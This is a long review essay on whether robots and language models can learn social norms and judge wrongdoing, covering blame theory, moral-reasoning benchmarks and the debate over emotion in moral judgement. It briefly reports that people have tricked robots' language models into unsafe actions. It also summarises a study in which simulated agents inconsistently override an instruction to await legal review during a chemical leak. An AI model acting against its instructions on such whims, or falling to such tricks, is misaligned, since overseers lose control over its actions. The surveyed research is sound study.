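The difference appears when something changes or goes wrong. Under the 2019 paper's definition, an agent complies with a norm only if it acts because enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand it of each other. If the ward gives up its quiet hours, a robot that follows the norm has a reason to stop whispering, while a robot with the goal of being quiet will whisper until somebody reprograms it. Malle and colleagues also point out that a machine that has learned only which action is best cannot tell when two norms conflict.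 It therefore can't explain to the startled nurse why it shouted. Goals may be enough for acceptable behaviour, but a robot needs norms to account for its actions.

### Programming, watching and teaching

Programming may be the best way to give a robot a few important norms, but Malle and Scheutz think that nobody could program in the whole network of human norms in advance. Even when a rule is programmed in, the robot still has to recognise the cases that the rule covers.

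Watching people avoids this, but it works badly for prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that a robot could observe. A robot might spend a year on a ward without learning that nurses must not read out one patient's diagnosis to another. It may also mistake desires for norms. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue even though they would all rather be served immediately, so something other than desire must keep them in line. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) provides some evidence that people separate norms from desires when they infer norms from others' behaviour.

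Learning norms has proved harder for machines. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's values from their behaviour, cannot by itself distinguish what benefits the person from what benefits the community. It also struggles with norms that apply only to some people. Malle and colleagues say that a system using this method in a classroom would infer that the teacher was breaking the norms that the pupils follow. On a hospital ward, it might infer from doctors' approval of morphine that anyone may approve it.

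A robot could also learn from approval and disapproval, but people rarely praise anyone for meeting a norm. They express disapproval less often in communities where most people behave well, so the best wards would teach the robot least. And no hospital would let a robot discover by trial and error how patients react to the wrong dose. Learning from films, as Malle suggests, would be safer, though people would have to help label what happens. (A robot that learned from hospital dramas would have some strange ideas about how doctors spend their time.)

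Teaching is more direct, because a nurse can tell the robot to be quiet, but she will probably not say where the rule begins, when it ends or whether it covers alarms. The robot has to understand that most rules apply to the setting in which people state them. Some teachers will also be malicious, like the users who corrupted the chatbot Tay. Malle and colleagues reply that children have bad teachers too and that we have to trust communities to make up for them, but this is less reassuring for a robot with access to opioids than for a child.

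They recommend a hybrid in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the robot then learns from instruction, observation and advice. This seems right, but it leaves open which of the starting norms the robot may revise. For example, a robot nurse should be able to revise its norms about quiet hours, but it should not learn from careless night staff that the doctor's approval is optional.

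In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) question whether norms should be located only in the machine. They argue that people and machines may need to negotiate what a norm requires as they work together. A hospital could do some of this with ordinary equipment, such as a switch at the nurses' station that signals to the robot when quiet hours begin.

### What language models changed

In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. Language models, especially those that also take in images, have since made much more of this recognition possible. They have also learned many norms from text, because people write about norms all the time.

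Language models also let a designer write a robot's rules in English and place them in the instructions that the model reads before it acts. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call such a list of rules a constitution. When someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots, they objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues cite this objection to show that it no longer holds.

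They also built the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell that an instruction is undesirable in its context. Cutting the leg off a table with a chainsaw may be appropriate for a robot that demolishes wooden structures, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. To get enough dangerous situations without endangering anyone, they generated them from hospital injury reports and edited photographs of homes and offices. With the best constitution, models agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. Constitutions generated from the data did better than human-written ones, and automatic rewriting raised agreement for one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

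These are good results for obvious dangers, but the robot nurse's difficulty is that norms conflict. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such conflicts, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe, and the best answer is to reach dry ground first. The model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it, and also mark every sensible action.

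The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right on 53.7% of the questions, compared with 92.4% for humans. The researchers had two people check every question and sorted out any they disagreed on, so the human score would probably be lower on messier cases. Without the video, Gemini scored only 22.1%, so it was not just guessing from the wording.

Another model, o4-mini, chose the right action slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (60.2% of the time against 58.9%) and would have ranked first if only actions were scored. But it got both the action and the justification right on only 50.0% of the questions, so in about one question in ten it chose the right action and the wrong reason for it. This is the gap between moral performance and moral competence. Even a correct choice of justification does not prove that the justification produced the action, and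 Rezaei and colleagues say that they did not examine the models' internal reasoning.

They sorted the errors in the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks. More than 70% came from faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. In the better models, a larger share of the errors came from ranking the norms wrongly. So machines may master the other properties before flexible ranking, which Malle and Scheutz put last.

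### Danger in words and danger in video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found more problems with perception. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, uses 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. In one scenario, based on a hospital report, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to predict the likely injury and its severity, and assess whether a proposed action would help.

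When tested in text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored lower, at 74%, when judging how an action would change the risk. On video, accuracy in recognising risks was 40 points lower than in text for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. When the models had to point at objects while respecting limits such as a maximum weight, they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The smaller, faster models that could run inside a robot generally did worse than the large ones, although all of them improved with more time to reason.

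The two benchmarks' results seem to conflict on whether seeing or judging is harder because the benchmarks test different things. Most people know that a child should not swallow someone else's pills, so once a model has a description of that scene, it has little left to judge. EgoNormia uses scenes chosen because their norms conflict, so a model can see everything clearly and still choose badly. The morphine case would be hard in both ways, since the robot has to notice how distressed the patient is and then decide how much that should count.

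All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, so they show what was difficult but not how well the best model would do today. Newer work also criticises the tests. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls text-only benchmarks useful but limited as a guide to robots, because they involve no physical action. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that checking whether a robot accepts or refuses an instruction is too crude a test of how it handles risk. Its own test includes the choice of whether to recover alone or hand control to a person.

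A high score on ordinary instructions does not show that a robot will stay safe when people try to trick it. According to Sermanet and colleagues, researchers have already shown that people can trick the language models in commercial robots into unsafe behaviour. EgoNormia's seven categories of norms include safety, privacy and politeness but not fairness, so a robot could do well on all seven and still answer some patients' calls more slowly because of their religion or disability.

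Google DeepMind announced its latest robot models in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Carolina Parada (2026) calls the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's safest for following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the model stops a humanoid robot when someone is close and lets it resume only when the area is clear. These are the company's claims about its own product, and they concern collisions, which are a small part of what a nurse has to avoid.

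The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Parada's announcement gives no scores for it. It makes sense to reward asking for help, which would prevent many of the mistakes a robot nurse could make. But in Malle's example, the robot has already tried to ask, and nobody can reach the doctor.

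## How can a machine judge wrongdoing, and how well do current systems do it?

A robot that knows a ward's norms can notice when somebody breaks one, but it needs more information before it can blame that person fairly. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes what information people look for and in what order. Its path model is a theory of human psychology, but it reads much like a procedure a programmer could write.

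### The steps of blame

Blame begins when an observer detects an event that violates a norm, such as a long scratch on a parked car. The observer then asks whether an agent caused it. If a falling branch scratched the car, the owner may be furious but has nobody to blame. If a person did it, the observer decides whether the act was intentional, and what the observer asks next depends on the answer.

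If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons, and blames her less if they justify the act, as self-defence might, and more if they are selfish or vengeful. If the act was unintentional, according to the model, the observer blames her only if he thinks she had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Her obligations depend on such things as her role and her relationship to the people involved. Capacity means being able to foresee the event and physically able to stop it.

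This order saves effort, since nobody needs to look for the reasons behind an accident. It is also usually easier to find out whether someone had an obligation than whether they had the capacity, so people tend to consider obligation first. But people skip steps when they already know the answers. Anyone who hears of a school shooting, for example, knows at once that a person did it intentionally and that no reason could justify it.

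Blame also requires what Malle and colleagues call warrant, meaning grounds that the blamer can offer to others. People may say that something is just wrong without being able to explain why, but they can't acceptably say that a man deserves blame and then refuse to give a reason. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, attributes this to the harm that blaming can do to the critic and the community as well as the accused. Communities set standards of evidence to limit that harm. This makes the path model attractive for robots, because the answers at each step are also the grounds for the final judgement. A robot that stored those answers could use them to explain its judgement to the accused nurse.

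### Sharon and the t-shirt

Malle and Scheutz use an example to show where the two paths separate. Sharon took a t-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people who read only that sentence judge the act intentional. Depending on the version of the story, readers then learn either that she was homeless and needed a shirt, or that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room.

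| Step | She needed a shirt | She forgot she was wearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an event violate a norm? | Yes, an unpaid shirt left the shop | Yes, an unpaid shirt left the shop |
| Did Sharon cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did she do it intentionally? | Yes, and her need was the reason | No |
| What matters next? | Whether her need justifies taking it | Whether she should and could have noticed |

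The shop has lost a shirt in both versions, so a machine that could only detect violations would treat them alike. The difference appears at the third step.

If Sharon needed the shirt, the observer has to decide how far being homeless justifies theft. A shopkeeper and a social worker could agree that she took the shirt on purpose and needed it, and still disagree about how much to blame her. They can use the path model to see which question they disagree about, but not to answer it.

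If Sharon forgot, her need is irrelevant. Customers ought to check what they are wearing before they leave, so she had that obligation. Whether she had the capacity to meet it depends on details the story leaves out. If a fire alarm had just gone off, she had little chance to notice the shirt and deserves little or no blame. If a friend had pointed it out at the door and she kept walking, taking it was not an accident, and the observer should ask for her reasons instead.

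Malle and Scheutz suggest a simple way for a machine to handle such sentences. It would start with a fairly high probability that Sharon acted intentionally, then raise it on reading "needed a shirt" and lower it on reading "forgot to take it off". It would also assign more disapproval to stealing a t-shirt than to carrying one off by accident. This works for the two sentences, but it would be easy to fool. If the sentence were "She told the guard that she forgot to take it off", the machine would still lower the probability, even though a thief would also claim to have forgotten.

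A robot in the shop would find this harder than the reader does, because it would not have the second sentence. It would see a woman leave with a price tag hanging from her sleeve. To judge her fairly, it would have to recognise that it did not yet know whether she meant to take the shirt, and then ask her.

### Do people really blame in this order?

Good evidence supports many of the individual steps. Children as young as five understand that doing something bad intentionally is worse than doing it by accident, though they master justifications only gradually between five and nine. Hamilton found that people in higher positions had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and received more blame when those outcomes occurred. Creyer and Gürhan found that people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when something drew their attention to the option of putting on seat belts. But there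 is little direct evidence about obligation, since most experiments use characters who obviously had an obligation. Malle's own laboratory ran the first comprehensive tests of the model.

Other psychologists think that blame often comes earlier. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues that people spontaneously evaluate a harmful event and then review the evidence with a bias towards blaming someone. A shopkeeper who disliked Sharon might decide that she must have felt the shirt under her coat. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) contrasts such "blame-early" models with "blame-late" models, in which people infer what was in someone's mind before blaming them, and tries to fit both into its own model. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* (Spellman) suggests that influence may run in both directions, as people go back and forth between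 blame, causes and what might have happened instead.

Robot designers may not need to settle who is right about people, because they could make a machine follow the path even if people often depart from it. The result might be fairer than a human judge. The more serious problem is that a judge can follow every step and still blame the wrong person. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, discuss cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Malle and colleagues can explain some victim-blaming within their model. They cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently were more likely to think she could have prevented the attack, and so blamed her more. A robot that checked only whether someone could have prevented harm would make the same mistake. It would also need to take into account that the victim had no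 obligation to prevent another person's crime.

### From Delphi to the question of competence

Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early attempt to have a language model give moral verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) say that systems like Delphi model common moral intuitions well but lack the deeper competence that ethical reasoning requires. They compare this to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at mathematics. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues (2022), whose models did better than humans on ethics datasets but made mistakes that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing anything morally important could reverse the models' verdicts.

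This is the difference between moral performance and moral competence, and it became the basis of a research programme in 2026. In a paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued that existing tests measure only performance. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that "you can perform well but not understand." Many people like the moral advice that AI systems give, but May thinks calling the systems moral experts presumes a capacity that nobody has a test for. He does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

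Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for moral competence. One is the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning. Language models have read most of the well-known moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory. More fundamentally, the way these models work doesn't guarantee that the process behind a verdict resembles the argument the model gives for it. One response is to write unfamiliar cases. An example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that a model is unlikely to have seen discussed much.

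Another difficulty, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations interact and their relevance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but often fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details of the same case. In Sharon's case, a competent judge should change its verdict if a shop assistant had told her she could keep the shirt, but not if the shirt was blue instead of green. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

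The last difficulty is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business, so a single answer key won't work for a model used all over the world. Cleverer test questions can't solve this problem, and Haas and colleagues think it may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the right considerations. To detect imitation, the paper instead proposes challenging each step of a model's argument with critical questions, on the theory that an imitation should break down under them. This resembles the path model's demand for warrant. However, a fluent model might be good at answering critical questions for the same reason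 it was good at producing the argument.

Few earlier studies ran tests like these. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some reference answer. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. They judged that only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to pick out the morally relevant details. A robot in Sharon's shop would have to pick out those details and tell when it needed more information before it could judge her.

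### Can models notice what matters?

Kilov and colleagues tested these abilities and three others. They asked models and people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

Their first experiment used 12 short cases from published research. Six language models answered them, and so did 22 people without philosophical training. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five abilities. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each system with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that system A beats system B is

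e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

where a and b are the two scores. They set the human score at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. It did significantly better than the humans on four of the five abilities, and no model did significantly worse than them on any.

For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished stories about everyday life. They removed morally loaded words and left the important features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than untrained humans at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time, down from 53%. It and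 Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

So these models could reason acceptably about the features they had found but were less good at finding them. Malle and colleagues describe detecting a violation as a simple process for the human mind, much simpler than assigning blame. For some of the language models, noticing what mattered seems to have been the harder part, though the comparison is loose because a relevant feature need not be a violation. The result also suggests that published cases make the task easier by identifying some of the relevant features. If a case says Sharon "stole" a shirt, the model doesn't have to work out which norm applies or whether she acted intentionally.

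The differences are modest, however, and the human standard was high because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but took the first answer from each model. GPT-4o rewrote the stories for the second experiment, which might have made them easier for GPT-4o to read. The raters could also have responded to style. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent language, and a rater who does this may give a fluent answer too much credit.

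Surprisingly, the philosophers did no better than the other humans. Moral philosophy may be little help with everyday problems, or untrained raters may be unable to recognise what is good about a philosopher's answer. If the raters are the problem, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

### Do models know more than their answers show?

Zhu and the philosopher Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, later argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that researchers had underestimated the models by setting them the wrong task.

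They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, of which 500 are public. Its makers, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), present it in *MoReBench* as a test of whether a model's decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning instead of surface-level compliance. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria that a good analysis should meet. A criterion for Sharon's case might be that the analysis considers whether she knew she was wearing the shirt. In the original test, a model writes an open-ended analysis, and an automated judge decides which criteria the analysis meets.

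Zhu and Lazar object that nobody discussing a dilemma mentions every consideration they know of. The philosophers' task was to list considerations, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the same task. On a sample of 100 cases, they measured how much of each human rubric also appeared in the model's.

| Model | Share of human rubric in the model's rubric | Score for open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
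| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (small) | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Across 11 models and another 100 cases, they also counted 5,748 considerations that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the humans listed, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They think the ratio would probably be larger on the full set, because they had picked the cases in which humans seemed to have the most unique considerations. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

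This is good evidence that the models know which considerations tend to matter, even when their open-ended answers score low. It is weaker evidence that they can judge well. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended analyses scored 18 points lower. If a test of moral reasoning barely separates a small model from much larger ones, it may be measuring something that is easy to pick up from text. The capture score also counts only how many of the human points a model includes, so adding trivial ones doesn't lower the score. A model that listed everything that could matter about Sharon, including her age, the price of the shirt and the shop's returns policy, would score well without having decided anything.

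Zhu and Lazar accept part of this. They say that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, whereas an open-ended answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a reasonable argument. Their result also doesn't overturn Kilov's second experiment. MoReBench uses carefully curated dilemmas, while the models in that experiment had to find the moral features in a story where they weren't pointed out, and knowing that intention matters doesn't guarantee noticing the details that bear on it.

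### Do models rank values consistently?

Weighing considerations requires some stable idea of which matter more. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have one. The test relied on transitivity, which means that if a model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. If it instead judges C worse than A, no ranking can describe its choices.

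They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each of which violated a different moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or sanctity, and had them choose the worse violation. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. A model's answers involve chance, so the researchers read off the probability that it assigned to each option and applied three tests:

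- The weak test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time for every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- The strict test requires the model to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. Only eight passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The mixture test allows the model to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive. Only 13 passed.

Fewer sets passed the mixture test than the weak one, even though the mixture test allows more than one ranking. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time, B worse than C 90% of the time, and A worse than C 60% of the time. It passes the weak test with the ranking A, B, C. If its answers were drawn from a mixture of consistent rankings, at most 10% of the draws would place B above A, and at most 10% would place C above B. At least 80% would therefore place A above B and B above C, and so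 A above C. The model fails the mixture test because it judges A worse than C only 60% of the time.

The most worrying result was how much the order of the options mattered. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad only because the options swapped places. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' answers could shift when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

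When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. Most human participants in an earlier study had also put those two at the ends. But no individual set matched its model's average ranking. Any study that uses a model's average moral values to conclude that they resemble ours could therefore be misleading.

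There are reasons not to read too much into these results. The researchers recorded the start of each answer, before the model could reason, and models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can think first. People also change their moral choices when the order of the options changes. A ranking that varies with severity need not be a fault, since Malle and Scheutz think people rearrange their own norms from one context to another, but no theory of context justifies changing a ranking because the options came in a different order. *Position* (2026) criticizes researchers for often using tests of moral values as stand-ins for tests of competence with norms. A nurse who ranks care above authority in the abstract still has to know whether a particular patient may have morphine.

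Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked for consistency in actions. They put nine models in charge of simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical is leaking. Its instructions say to wait for legal review, but waiting will probably cause a harmful spill. The researchers did not say which choice was right. They required only that a model's choices meet four conditions:

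- Rewording the situation should not change the choice.
- As the danger rises, the model may change its mind at some point but should not go back and forth.
- It should not choose almost at random.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model should take it.

The last condition matters because a very crude machine could meet the others. A system that never intervened would be perfectly stable. It would fail only by doing nothing when the manager gave permission to stop the leak.

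Each model went through 10,500 trials. None behaved coherently across all three jobs, and success in one did not predict success in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. The trials were scripted scenes with a single decision, so a deployed robot might behave differently. Libert and colleagues conclude that no one can yet meaningfully align such agents with human values. This seems too strong, since a hospital could restrict a robot to tasks on which it behaves consistently, though it would have to test each task separately.

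### Which disagreements could more data settle?

Some of these disputes are about results, and better experiments could settle them. Zhu and Lazar tested newer models than Kilov did, and used an easier kind of case. Researchers could give the newest models the untidy stories and ask them to list what matters. If their lists matched a good human list, models would no longer seem bad at noticing it. Wasson's team could also repeat their test with models that reason before they answer. If the circles disappeared and the order of the options stopped mattering, the original result would apply only to snap judgements.

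Almost all of these tests also concern what someone should do, or which act is worse. They are less informative about whether a model can blame people fairly, which requires it to separate what Sharon did from what she meant to do and what she could have prevented. A test built on the path model could change one of these facts at a time and check whether the verdict changed as it should.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the scores. Zhu and Lazar treat moral reasoning as the ability to find the relevant facts, see why they matter, weigh them and recommend something reasonable. Libert and colleagues require coherent choices but deliberately leave open what the right choices are, so a model could meet their standard with values most people would find repugnant. Haas and colleagues require that the relevant considerations produce the answer. Malle's definition refers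 to what people expect of one another, and people expect a judge to be able to give reasons. There is also no agreement on who should decide which answers are correct. If reasonable people can disagree about how far need excuses theft, a model whose answer differs from a philosopher's rubric is not necessarily wrong.

The requirement that a verdict have the right source matters in practice. Two robots might both excuse Sharon when she walks out in the shirt she tried on, one because it has worked out that she forgot, and the other because the stories it has read about fitting rooms usually end in an innocent mix-up. They would get the same score on this case, but the second robot would also excuse a thief who uses the fitting room to hide shirts under his coat.

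## Does moral judgement need emotion?

A robot could work out that Sharon forgot she was wearing the shirt without feeling anything for her or for the shopkeeper. Some philosophers would say that the robot had not made a moral judgement. Malle disagrees, because he thinks nobody has shown that moral judgement requires feeling. Both sides cite experiments, but these often test different claims.

### Four claims about emotion

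Suppose a nurse finds out that a colleague has been stealing patients' morphine and refilling the vials with salt water. She is furious, and she judges that he has done something wrong. Someone who says that emotion matters to her judgement could mean any of four things:

- Emotion accompanies moral judgement. She is angry while she judges, perhaps because she has judged.
- Emotion influences moral judgement. She condemns him more harshly than she would if she were calm.
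- People need emotion to learn how to judge. She can recognise cruelty now only because other children's crying upset her when she was small.
- Emotion is part of what a moral judgement is. Without anger, or at least a tendency to become angry, she would know only that he had broken a rule.

Almost nobody denies that emotion often accompanies moral judgement, but a robot without feelings could still judge well, even if humans always feel something when they judge. Nor does it rule out such a robot that emotion influences human judgement, since anger can make a person's judgement worse as well as better. But if feeling is part of judging, the robot could not make moral judgements at all. If people need emotion only to learn moral judgement, the robot would have to learn it some other way.

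### Sentimentalists and rationalists

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on feeling. David Hume gave the classic argument for it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find motives, actions and facts, but no vice until you look inward and find your own disapproval.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt discussed people's reactions to a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Most people immediately say it is wrong and then look for a reason. When the interviewer points out that the story rules out their reason, they look for another. Many run out of reasons but don't change their minds. Haidt concluded that quick, emotional intuitions produce most moral judgements, and that people usually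 reason afterwards to defend them.

Haidt's theory is mainly about what causes moral judgements. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), the philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further and argues that judging something wrong consists in having a sentiment against it. He defines a sentiment as a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger and guilt. On this view, a nurse who calmly says that stealing morphine is wrong still makes a moral judgement, because she would be angry if she saw it happen. A robot without such a disposition would not be making a moral judgement if it said the same thing.

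Rationalists think that moral judgement comes from reasoning, whatever feelings go with it. Immanuel Kant described a philanthropist whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps people because he recognises that it is his duty. Kant thought that only then did the man's help have real moral worth. (Most patients would probably prefer the nurse who likes them.)

Modern rationalists argue from psychology. In a 2009 review, Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser found plenty of evidence that emotion accompanies moral judgement, but not enough to show that judgement needs emotion. They suggested that people judge by working out causes and intentions, and that emotion often follows the judgement and moves them to act on it. Joshua May defends a similar view in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018).

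Their view that judgement comes before emotion is somewhat plausible. Before the nurse can be angry with her colleague, she has to believe that he took the morphine, and if she learned that a pharmacist had mislabelled the vials, she would be angry with the pharmacist instead, or no longer angry. Malle makes the related point that moral emotions such as anger and resentment require particular cognitive processes. But a sentimentalist can accept that facts guide the nurse's anger and still hold that the anger, or the tendency to it, is what makes her conclusion a moral one.

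### What disgust experiments found

If feelings help cause moral judgements, then giving people a feeling unrelated to the case should change their verdicts. Several experiments seemed to show this. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, and these people judged stories more harshly when the word appeared in them. A few even condemned a student who had only chosen discussion topics. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged wrongdoing more severely.

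These results have not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 experiments on disgust and found that it increased condemnation by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect vanished. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then had a group of laboratories repeat the drink experiment on 1,137 people, and the bitter drink made no clear difference.

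Sentimentalists should no longer rely on disgust experiments, but the failures weaken sentimentalism less than they may seem to. Disgust caused by a bad taste is not about the crime being judged. The nurse is angry about the stolen morphine, and that anger could affect her judgement even if a foul smell in the corridor would not. Even a successful experiment would not have shown that judgement needs emotion, since the participants who drank water instead of the bad-tasting drink also made moral judgements.

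Disgust is also only one emotion. *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment* cites an experiment in which people gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas after researchers had put them in a good mood. This too is evidence that emotion can influence moral judgement, not that moral judgement needs it.

### Can people with psychopathy tell right from wrong?

To find out whether people can make moral judgements without emotion, researchers need to study people who lack it, and many have looked for them in prisons. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and, on the usual description, a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers often assess it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 points.

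The psychologist James Blair tested whether such offenders distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. In the task, as Levy (2014) describes it in *Psychopaths and blame*, a child hears about talking in class and about hitting, then says whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three reliably say that the teacher can permit talking but not hitting, so they grasp that some acts are wrong whatever the people in charge say.

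Blair's small group of offenders with psychopathy did not reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they were too strict, and tended to say that nobody could make any of the acts acceptable. One explanation, which fits sentimentalism well, is that they don't empathise with victims, so they can't see that a victim's pain is a reason against hitting even when a teacher allows it. A simpler explanation is that prisoners who hope for release have a good reason to tell a psychologist that everything is wrong.

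Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a version of the task in which 109 imprisoned offenders had to sort the acts into the two kinds, so nobody could look good by condemning them all. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. Some components of psychopathy helped to explain performance, but so did IQ, which is unrelated to psychopathy. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

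This is a better test than Blair's, with many more people, but a sentimentalist can still object that an offender could sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones other people treat as serious, without believing that they are wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate personal judgement from knowledge of other people's views by asking some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their understanding of what society thinks and in their own standards.

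Other studies use dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Most of the studies used either sacrificial dilemmas like this one or tests of how people reason about moral problems. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more utilitarian answers, but the correlation was only 0.16, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers. For moral reasoning the correlation was 0.10, which could be due to chance.

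Even these small figures may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Individual results varied widely, and most of the samples were students or members of the public with varying levels of psychopathic traits, not offenders.

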